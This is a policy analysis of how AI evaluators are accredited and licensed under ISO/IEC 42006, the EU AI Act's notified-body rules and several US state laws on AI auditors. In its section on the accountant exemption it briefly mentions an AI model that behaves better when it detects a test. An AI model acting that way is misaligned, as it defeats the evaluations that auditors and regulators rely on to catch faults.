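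To prevent misunderstanding, 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorize labeling products, processes or services. Certifiers are less careful in their publicity. DEKRA (2025) announced that its accreditation would help customers "demonstrate safe, secure, and trustworthy AI from design through deployment". ControlCase wrote that certification lets organizations demonstrate that their AI systems "are developed, deployed, and governed responsibly". Both statements could lead a buyer to think someone had examined the AI systems themselves.

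Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the British accountants' institute ICAEW, warned in the institute's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes assume 42006 covers any kind of AI audit, when it covers only audits against 42001. The Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, found 42001 itself "intentionally general", according to Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025). For higher-risk uses, it recommends combining 42001 with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria, as certifiers already do in food safety.

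### Standards for laboratories, product certifiers and certifiers of persons

ISO and IEC have separate standards for evaluators that do other kinds of work.

| Standard | Who needs to meet it | What they examine | On ANAB's list for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17021-1 with 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | An organization's procedures | Yes |
| 17025 | Testing laboratories | The item itself, by testing it | No |
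| 17065 | Product certifiers | Whether a product, process or service meets set requirements | No |
| 17024 | Certifiers of persons | An individual's competence | Yes |

The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, comes closest to addressing how AI systems are tested. Its requirements cover test methods and equipment as well as management, according to Lab Manager's *Preparing for an ISO/IEC 17025 Accreditation Assessment*. An accreditation body could apply it by asking a laboratory to show how it measures, for example, how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. The accreditation would apply only to particular tests, and running a fixed set of questions reliably does not show that a laboratory can discover a danger nobody thought to ask about.

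A product certifier under 17065 can use a laboratory's results to decide whether a product meets a set of requirements. The resulting certificate would cover the AI system itself, as many buyers wrongly expect a 42001 certificate to do. The introduction to 42006 allows a 17065 scheme to take a 42001 certificate into account, so certifiers need not repeat the same checks.

Accreditation for testing AI models is hard to find. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists accreditation only for certifiers of management systems and of persons. Other accreditation bodies may accredit laboratories for some AI tests, but an American state that wanted to require accredited testing of AI models could not rely on an existing ANAB program. Before the final version of 42001 came out, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot that reviewed AI-enabled products and services along the lines of 17065 and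 also audited an organization's management system. The accreditation program that followed is for certifiers of management systems.

Certification of persons has moved faster. ISO revised 17024 in March 2026, though accreditations under the 2012 edition continue. In August PECB (2026) became the first organization with UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. A year earlier, UKAS had accredited no organization that certifies skill in AI assurance. TRECCERT has a similar accreditation from ANAB. These certifiers set examinations with known correct answers, so the results are measured evidence of a candidate's knowledge of 42001 and of auditing. But someone who knows both well may still overlook a fault in a real company.

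### The number of certifiers and the supply of auditors

No official worldwide count of accredited ISO 42001 certifiers exists, but public announcements name at least ten. ANAB accredited Schellman first and has since accredited DEKRA, DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars, Sensiba and ControlCase. BSI (2026) has accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. UKAS has also accredited LRQA and, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026), ISOQAR. The Standards Council of Canada has accredited MHM Advisory.

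The true number is probably higher. In the fall of 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress, and it has since finished its pilot program, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ANAB had already received 15 applications early in its own program, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. Buyers can look up a firm in the ANAB and UKAS directories. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, which competes with unaccredited firms, warns buyers about the cheap certificates those firms sell. Costa is right that nobody has checked their competence and impartiality.

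Evidence of a shortage of qualified auditors is mostly indirect. ICAEW points out that few people have all the technical, auditing, ethical and legal skills needed to audit an AI management system. UKAS publicly invited technical experts to help with its assessments, which suggests that accreditation bodies need more technical experts too. ISO/IEC 42006 restricts supply further by forbidding certifiers to outsource audits to other organizations, although they can still contract individual auditors.

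To address the mix of skills required, the standard lets a team meet many of the requirements collectively, so a machine-learning engineer and an experienced auditor can cover each other's gaps. Individual certificates such as PECB's may also attract more people to the work and make them easier to find. The Canadian accreditation body accredited its first certifier while 42006 was still a draft, reasoning that its pilot had provided enough evidence to set expectations for competence.

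The allowance for information-security audits makes many more people eligible to lead audit teams, but it accepts less experience with AI. Its rationale was practical: ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so few people could have taken part in three audits against it by the time ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025. From 2028 that rationale will no longer apply, and accreditation bodies will be able to insist on the full requirement.

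## EU notified bodies under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some AI systems to go through a conformity assessment before sale. The assessor checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For certain systems, the assessor must be a notified body. To license one, a national authority designates an evaluator and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the name. Notified bodies have long assessed medical devices, lifts and other products. The AI Act requires them for few systems, but its criteria for them cover honesty, competence and solvency more fully than Nevada's rules do.

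### When a provider needs a notified body

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and Article 43 determines who carries it out. Often this is the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonized standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
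| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| System for another listed use, such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | The law on that product decides; the AI Act's procedures do not apply |

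The Act lists eight high-risk areas of use, and only biometrics can require a notified body. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can assess the software itself. Even a provider of face recognition can avoid a notified body by fully applying harmonized standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. However, the standards for the AI Act were still pending in July 2026, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). Without them, biometric providers must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place (Zenner, 2024, *AIA Responsibilities of the MS*).

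AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, criticize this dependence on older laws. For example, the EU regulation on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. AI in such a device is therefore exempt from assessment by a notified body and from all the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this.

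The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, further reduced the number of assessments. It moved machinery into the group of products outside the AI Act's procedures. It also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of radio spectrum. Systems of a type and model already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect need no assessment until their design changes significantly, which gives providers some reason to launch early.

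General-purpose models come under separate rules that require no notified body. Providers of high-risk systems can assess most of the listed uses themselves. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, omits this and says that high-risk systems need a notified body.

### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 sets the criteria for notified bodies in 12 paragraphs. The table follows the Commission's consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*.

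| Paragraph | Requirement | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Established under a member state's law, with legal personality | None of the three, though it gives injured parties someone to sue |
| 2 | Suitable organization, quality management, resources and cybersecurity | Mostly competence |
| 3 | Structure and reporting lines that give confidence in the results | Honesty and competence |
| 4 | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | Honesty |
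| 5 | No direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI; no conflicting work such as consulting | Honesty |
| 6 | Documented procedures to protect impartiality | Honesty |
| 7 | Confidentiality | None of the three |
| 8 | Procedures that take account of the provider's size and sector and the system's complexity | Partly competence |
| 9 | Appropriate liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or the assessment | Solvency |
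| 10 | The highest professional integrity and the necessary competence | Honesty and competence |
| 11 | Enough in-house experts on AI, data and the Act's requirements | Competence |
| 12 | Coordination with other notified bodies; knowledge of current standards | Competence |

The independence rules in Article 31 address both wrongful failures and false passes. Paragraph 4 forbids ties to a provider's competitors, because a notified body owned by a competitor might refuse a good system. Paragraph 5 bars a body from helping to build high-risk AI and then selling assessments of it. But the article sets no waiting period for staff who change jobs. An engineer who left a face-recognition company last month might be able to assess its product, unless the authority counts this as a conflict under paragraph 5's general wording. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is clearer, and normally sets a two-year wait for staff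 who have advised a client.

The provider still pays the notified body and, in most cases, can choose any of those designated for its kind of system. The Act makes it harder to shop around for a favorable result. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. Notified bodies must also tell one another, and the authority that designated them, about certificates they have refused, whereas Nevada's certifiers do not have to record refusals.

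Confidentiality protects providers' trade secrets, and without it providers would be reluctant to hand over training data. A notified body's staff may share what they learn with the authorities responsible for notified bodies in the member state where they work. They may warn the public about a dangerous system only if a law requires disclosure.

Notified bodies must have "appropriate" insurance, but the Act sets no minimum sum. Recital 126, an introductory passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 126*, lists independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interest and cybersecurity as the main criteria and omits insurance. The policy must cover the body's assessment work, but this doesn't settle whether an injured patient has a claim against the body. That question arose when women with faulty French breast implants sued a German notified body.

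Paragraph 11 requires "permanent availability" of enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It does not specify how many staff or how much experience is enough, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum years of work, hours of training and days of auditing. The Commission has planned guidelines on the competences of notified bodies, according to a document on IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, and these could fill the gap. Until then, two authorities could read the paragraph differently, and a body could apply to the more lenient one if it set up a company in that country.

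A notified body's work demands more technical skill than an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Under Annex VII, the Act's procedure for notified bodies, the assessors examine the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. They can access the training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy them, they must carry out suitable tests themselves, and as a last resort they can ask for access to the trained model. A notified body therefore needs people who can test a model as well as people who can audit a company. But Article 31 does not require an applicant to demonstrate this skill by having its staff look for faults in a system whose faults the authority already knows.

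### Applying for designation

An applicant files with the notifying authority in its home member state. This authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. Under Article 29, the applicant must describe the assessments it wants to perform, the procedures it would use and the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. It must also include an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify compliance with Article 31.

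Accreditation involves witnessed audits, so it can raise the grade of evidence from documented to observed. Without it, the authority could designate an applicant on documents alone. The Act gives the Commission and other member states two months after notification to object to an unaccredited body, compared with two weeks for an accredited one. The extra time helps only if one of them reads the file closely.

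The notifying authority must also have staff with expertise in information technology, AI and law, and it may not sell consulting or conformity assessments. The people who decide on a designation must be different from those who assessed the applicant. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the same separation within certifiers.

Under Article 32, if a body shows that it meets a harmonized standard for evaluators, the authority presumes that it meets the Article 31 requirements that the standard covers. General standards for evaluators cover impartiality and management in detail but contain little about AI, so an authority that relied on one for Article 31(11) would be presuming expertise that nobody had checked.

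A notified body may subcontract parts of an assessment under Article 33. It must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. It also needs enough expertise to judge the results, so it cannot approve a specialist's report without evaluating it. These rules could relieve the shortage of AI experts by letting a certification firm hire a laboratory that specializes in breaking into models. However, the provider must agree to the subcontractor, and could reject a laboratory known for finding embarrassing faults.

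### Which standard a notified body has to meet

Jacobs and colleagues explain that the standard for a notified body depends on the assessment procedure. EU product laws draw most of their procedures from a common set of modules, labeled A to H. In a type examination (module B), the evaluator examines a product's design, usually with a specimen. Under full quality assurance (module H), it audits the manufacturer's quality system. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends a standard for each procedure. Its advice is not binding, but it guides authorities where neither the EU nor the member state has specified a standard.

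| Procedure | Standard that EA prefers |
|---|---|
| Annex VII of the AI Act | ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers |
| Most modules in the product laws | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module H for several kinds of product | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers of management systems, plus proof of product knowledge |
| Two kinds of supervised product check, and the final inspection of lifts | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies |

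EA chose 17065 for Annex VII because the procedure covers the technical documentation as well as the quality system. A body accredited only to 17021-1 would not have shown that it can assess technology, so EA also requires such a body's auditors to be able "to make professional judgments related to product requirements". The standard for inspection bodies does not cover quality systems. EA considers this gap harmless because the two product checks do not require an outside assessor and the lift inspection always accompanies a fuller procedure.

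Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these standards are generally suitable for assessing AI. This seems too generous for module H, because an auditor can judge radio equipment well without knowing how to test the AI model inside it. Their conclusion is easier to defend for the overall combination of skills than for AI expertise, which legislators did not consider when they assigned the modules in the product laws.

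A one-time examination reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose behavior is hard to predict, so assessors also need to know how the provider monitors the system and responds to failures. Under the original Act, some AI products would have received a technical assessment without an audit of the quality system. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendments added the audit for these products but dropped the technical assessment. BSI (2026), itself a notified body, asked legislators to restore the provisions that let assessors examine training and test data.

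When a notified body is involved in assessing a high-risk AI product, the final law requires it to assess the quality system, examine the technical documentation and return for periodic audits. Bodies that have only done type examinations will need staff who can audit a software company, and those that have only audited quality systems will need staff who can examine data and models.

### Suspension, withdrawal and challenges

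Article 36 requires the national authority to investigate when it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements of Article 31 or neglects its duties. The authority hears the body's side and can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Incompetence is therefore an explicit ground for losing the license, unlike in Nevada. The body must inform affected providers within ten days.

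The authority also has to assess how the failure affects certificates the body has already issued. It reports its findings within three months and makes the body suspend or withdraw any certificates the body should not have issued. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

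Under Article 37, the Commission investigates doubts about a notified body's competence and can ask the member state to act. If the member state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. This protects other countries from a lax authority, since a certificate from one member state allows a system to be sold in all of them.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

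The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the eight listed areas of use, including biometrics, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products, they apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The provisions on designation have applied since August 2, 2025, so notified bodies can qualify well before providers need them.

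An evaluator that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now file one application and go through one assessment, but only if the product law provides for this. An evaluator already designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. It can submit documents from its earlier designations to speed up the procedure.

Each designation now uses a list of 22 codes to specify what a body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws and three to kinds of biometric system. The other eight describe types of technology, such as systems that process text or systems that process images and video. This is more precise than India's accreditation of AI certifiers, but a single code covers all generative AI, and AI agents share a code with other emerging technologies. A body that has tested only image generators could claim experience under the same code as one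 that tests chatbots for medical advice.

A transitional rule lets bodies designated under product laws assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. It applies only if the earlier designation procedure examined the matters in paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11 of Article 31, which concern independence, integrity and competence. Those paragraphs don't include the insurance requirement, though the product law may have its own. The competence condition is hard to interpret because an authority designating a body to inspect lifts had no reason to ask whether its staff understood machine learning. If authorities apply paragraph 11 strictly, few such bodies will qualify, but if they accept general technical competence, the rule will admit bodies whose knowledge of AI nobody has tested.

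These bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by January 28, 2028. According to the regulation's introduction, their temporary power lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end six months before the high-risk rules for products take effect. The regulation has no rule for what happens to a body whose application is still pending.

In a few cases, providers will no longer choose their evaluator. The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems that need an outside assessment, namely those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away immediately if the body performs badly. The provider pays the body directly but cannot reward a lenient report with future contracts. The arrangement largely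 excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mainly affect biometric systems. It is still a useful model for licensing rules because the provider pays for the assessment without choosing the assessor.

### Designations by late 2026

As of late 2026, no published count of notified bodies under the AI Act is known. The Commission has to publish a list of these bodies with their identification numbers and permitted activities, and buyers should check it before relying on an evaluator's own announcement.

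Accreditation only supports a firm's application to become a notified body. The firm cannot act as one until a member state has designated it, notified the Commission and waited for objections. In March, DEKRA (2026) announced the first accreditation for assessing biometric AI under the Act, which it had received from the Dutch accreditation council for remote identification, emotion recognition and categorization of people. It described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated the claim, but accreditation alone does not give a firm that authority.

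Governments caused some of the delay, because evaluators cannot apply for designation until there is an authority to apply to. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reported that some had been late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

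Evaluators of medical devices have complained most. Their association, Team-NB, called for member states to coordinate because of the tight timetable in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It also told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardize enforcement and delay new products, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup notified bodies highlight issue*. The German industry association BVMed asked for at least 24 more months in *Simplification* (2025), but device makers got 12.

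In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, its response to the political agreement on the amendments, Team-NB expected bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices even after the postponement. It thought even a pragmatic designation procedure was unlikely to finish in time, and noted that missing standards make each assessment more complex. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but its warning about capacity is plausible. Only 20 of its 44 members were interested in an AI Act designation, according to RAPS's *Euro Convergence experts discuss AI Act's future*. A manufacturer whose usual notified body is among the other 24 would have to find a second evaluator or move its whole device file to a new one.

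### Reusing medical-device designations

The case for reusing existing designations is strongest for medical devices. Their notified bodies had to requalify under stricter EU regulations adopted in 2017, and they already audit quality systems and review software. A second full examination of their ownership, finances and management would take up scarce assessors' time and reveal little. Manufacturers also prefer one body to assess both a device and the AI inside it, since two bodies might demand conflicting changes. BSI welcomed the single application, saying it could shorten designation and build capacity faster.

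However, experience with devices does not show competence in AI. A reviewer may know how to check a heart monitor's electrical safety and software documentation, yet fail to notice that its AI model misses more heart attacks in women because the training data came mostly from men. Jacobs and colleagues give the related example of a system that becomes more biased as it learns from data influenced by its own outputs. Procedures for finding faults in physical production may not detect this. The amended law treats bias, unpredictable behavior and attacks on models as risks that the AI Act adds to those covered by product law.

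BSI's preparations support this objection. Its AI regulatory lead, Sarah Mathew, said that since 2021 the company had recruited AI experts to become technical reviewers and worked on its ability to audit algorithms. BSI would not have needed to do this if experience with medical devices had been enough. Her account also suggests that an established notified body can acquire the missing skills, though it took BSI years and smaller bodies may find it harder to compete for the same experts.

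The two positions are compatible if authorities assess the criteria separately. They can reuse most of the evidence on legal status, insurance and internal procedures, and spend their time checking whether the staff can assess AI. They also need to reassess independence, because a body with no ties to device makers may still do paid work for the company that supplied the AI model. The amended Article 29 allows this approach, because authorities may use earlier documents "as appropriate" and need not accept a device designation as proof of competence in AI.

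## American state laws on AI auditors

At least four American states worked on rules for AI evaluators in 2026. California enacted two laws on September 9. SB 813 instructs a state agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Connecticut authorized a pilot program for IVOs, Virginia ordered a study, and Ohio legislators held hearings on a bill.

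| Scheme | Status | Honesty: what applicants show | Competence: what applicants show | Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | How they handle conflicts of interest and stay independent | Technical staff, methods, ability to assess risks | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Nothing at entry; rules of conduct apply afterwards | A description of their methods | Nothing |
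| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Policies on independence and conflicts of interest | Staff qualifications and a plan with measurable targets | Nothing |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Independence from the AI industry | Staff qualifications and a plan that the attorney general finds adequate | Nothing |

None of the four texts requires an examination, insurance, a bond or capital, whereas Nevada at least requires a bond from its vehicle certifiers.

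The four schemes also don't require developers to use an evaluator, and neither does Nevada. But Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### California's criteria for verification organizations

By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and designation criteria for IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. SB 813 leaves the criteria themselves to the agency, but lists four that it must consider:

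- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it employs or otherwise engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships do not affect its judgment
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that company and no control by it over the conclusions.

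The act has two criteria for competence and two for honesty. It does not define "sufficient", so the agency could accept a résumé or require a practical test. The list is a minimum, so the agency could also require insurance. Applicants must meet the criteria "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". The agency could arguably rely on those words to make applicants demonstrate their methods on a real system, but it could also read them as a limit on what IVOs assess.

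An application must include the applicant's qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. The agency could use this last requirement to request earlier audit reports and ask the audited companies whether the reports are genuine.

Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it may not accept terms that make the payment, or its amount, depend on the result. This rule forbids a bonus for a favorable report, but it does not cover an IVO's hope that such a report will lead to a contract next year, because that hope does not have to appear in any terms.

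The agency's suspension procedures must consider six matters. Five, such as material misrepresentations and conflicts of interest, closely follow the July version of the bill. The final text adds cybersecurity lapses, which matter because an evaluator may hold a developer's confidential data or have access to an unreleased model. A false pass is not on the list, so to suspend an IVO over one, the agency would have to show that it resulted from a breach of standards or that it casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

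Two provisions will influence how strict the criteria become. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know where to look for faults, but they work for companies that IVOs may assess. The agency must also align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable. The easiest way to do that would be to accept accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, but that standard covers only audits of a company's procedures, whereas SB 813 refers to the risks that a system or model poses. If the agency accepted this accreditation as full proof of competence, it could designate an IVO that had never tested a model.

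A designated IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, relevant changes in its governance or funding, and changes to the information in its application. It does not have to report how many systems it assessed, how many it refused or what faults it found. The agency would need to request these figures separately to see whether an IVO ever gives an unfavorable verdict.

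Designation has a modest legal effect. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard that the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could present the audit as evidence of care, but the injured person could still win. The act also sets no date for the first designation, so the criteria could be ready in 2028 with no IVO designated.

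### California's registry of AI auditors

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The definition probably covers an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish, but not a test that the developer commissions for its own information, such as whether a model can help someone break into a bank. The Transparency Coalition's description of the law as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered firm is too broad.

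To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

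The operating procedure is the most useful item. An auditor that advertises a 95% detection rate has to explain where the figure comes from, and the agency publishes the explanation for competitors and researchers to examine. But an auditor can avoid this by making no accuracy claims, and it can redact trade secrets. The list does not include the names or qualifications of the people who do the audits.

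AB 1405 gives no grounds for refusing to register an auditor that files all the required information. The agency could make registration harder by adopting regulations and additional professional standards, but the act does not require it to.

### Rules for registered auditors

AB 1405 regulates honesty mainly by restricting ties between auditor and client. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. SB 813 explicitly bans pay that depends on the result, but only for IVOs. Such pay would probably also break AB 1405's general rule.

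Auditors also may not evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. They seem to be allowed to give advice, and an audit report must describe measures that would fix each fault the auditor found, where appropriate. The next year, the same auditor may have to judge whether its own suggestion worked. ISO/IEC 17021-1 avoids this conflict by forbidding certifiers to recommend specific solutions.

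Two rules cover people who move between the auditor and the client. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final text does not, so an auditor could apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

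AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform it, including any specialized expertise. ISO/IEC 42006 also lets a team pool its skills, but it sets minimum experience for each auditor, and accreditation bodies check that this minimum is met. In California, the auditor judges its own team's competence, and the agency is unlikely to check unless someone complains.

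Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps the reports until ten years after the auditor's registration ends and shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

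The auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain about false passes, especially because the act requires the auditor to give its report only to the client. AB 1405 forbids auditors from stopping employees who want to report to the authorities or punishing those who do. Auditors must also keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years, so the agency could have another evaluator repeat the analysis if a certified system later caused harm.

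### The exemption for accountants

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting most of its requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. These include the state's accountancy law and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An attestation is an accountant's formal report on whether a client's statement is correct.

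The case for this exemption is strongest for honesty, because accountants already must follow detailed independence rules and a state board can take away their licenses. A second set of rules would add cost without much benefit. Accountants have also passed examinations, which AB 1405 does not require of other auditors. But those examinations cover accounting, and an accountant who passed them may not recognize a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

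The exemption also covers competence. The paragraph that contains the independence rules also requires auditors to assemble a team with the necessary skills and to comply with any additional standards the agency adopts. Accountants satisfy the whole paragraph by following their profession's standards. If the agency later required auditors to pass a test in evaluating AI, accountants could therefore argue that the law already deemed them compliant.

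The AICPA code requires professional competence, so an accounting firm that accepted work it could not do would violate the code. But if the Government Operations Agency finds that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The Board, which was set up to regulate accountants, would then have to judge whether an AI audit was competent.

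### Registering auditors before standards exist

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405, arguing that a registry without standards would spread distrust. The enacted text gives this view some support, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Two registered auditors could therefore examine the same system by different methods and reach opposite conclusions. A buyer could not tell which to believe and might stop trusting both.

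Buyers could also trust the registry too much. It admits every auditor that files the required information, so registration is little evidence that an auditor is reliable. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but buyers who see only the advertising will miss that statement.

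Supporters present the two laws as parts of one plan. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on them, says SB 813 produces the standards and AB 1405 the registry. The final dates fit this account, since auditors must register a year after the criteria for IVOs are due. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have started enrollment on January 1, 2027, a year before the criteria are due. But the criteria apply only to auditors that seek designation as IVOs, which registered auditors need not do. Unless the agency uses its power to adopt standards for all registrants, the Chamber's objection will still apply in 2029 to registered auditors that don't seek designation.

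A registry is also useful even without standards. Without a registry, California would not know who sells AI audits and could not stop a dishonest auditor from selling more. The agency could also learn from the operating procedures auditors file which methods are common and where they conflict, which would help it write better standards.

The Chamber is therefore right that registration is a poor sign of quality, but this supports clearer labels more than it supports delay. The agency could require each advertisement to state that California has not tested the auditor. It could also publish confirmed cases of misconduct, since the act does not include complaints in the information buyers can see.

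### Ohio's proposal to license a plan

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) largely on the quality of their plans. An applicant would have to name the risks it wants to verify, define an acceptable level of mitigation for each, and propose measurable outcomes with baselines, targets, data sources and measurement methods. The applicant would also have to explain what it would require of developers, how it would monitor systems after verification, and when it would order corrections or withdraw its approval.

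For example, an applicant might propose to verify that chatbots do not encourage self-harm. It could count a chatbot's harmful answers in 10,000 simulated conversations with distressed users, record a baseline of 40 and set a target of no more than two. It would need to explain why the simulations are a reasonable proxy for real conversations, and repeat the measurement after the developer updates the model.

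The attorney general could issue a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The license would cover only the risks for which the plan is adequate, so an IVO with a good method for assessing self-harm risks could not use it to verify protection against cyberattacks. ISO accreditation for certifying AI management systems is much less specific.

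A plan with numbers is better evidence of competence than a résumé, because an applicant that doesn't understand a risk will struggle to define and measure it. But the plan is still only evidence on paper, because the bill does not require the attorney general to watch the applicant's staff carry it out. The numbers would become more useful after licensing, when each IVO would have to report its aggregated results every year and list the systems it had verified. The state could then compare this information with later reports of harm.

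The bill would create an advisory council whose members must be qualified to evaluate these plans, and the attorney general could delegate licensing to it. Members could not work for AI developers or own shares in them, except through funds. For a year after leaving, they could not work for a developer, an IVO or an applicant to become an IVO. These rules for council members are stricter than AB 1405's rules for auditors.

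An IVO could change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. Verifiers could therefore respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but they could also relax a target and issue certificates under the easier version for months before anyone objected.

The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified caused material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the IVO could get a chance to fix the problem if the public interest required it. Other grounds for revocation are a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

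Ohio's HB 628 had not passed as of September 2026, when the Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 628* listed three committee hearings in March and none since. All the witnesses at the first two hearings supported the bill, including the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. If the legislature does not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a false pass would be worth in Ohio

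Under HB 628, courts would presume that the developer or deployer of a verified system was not liable for injury or property damage if the harm arose from a risk the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* observes that this protection may encourage companies to apply for verification even though it is voluntary.

The presumption would be hard to overcome. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of certain misconduct by the company, such as acting recklessly, misleading the IVO, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a required correction. The person would also have to show that this misconduct caused the injury. A mistake by the IVO would not count, so the presumption would stand if a developer disclosed everything and a careless IVO approved the system anyway.

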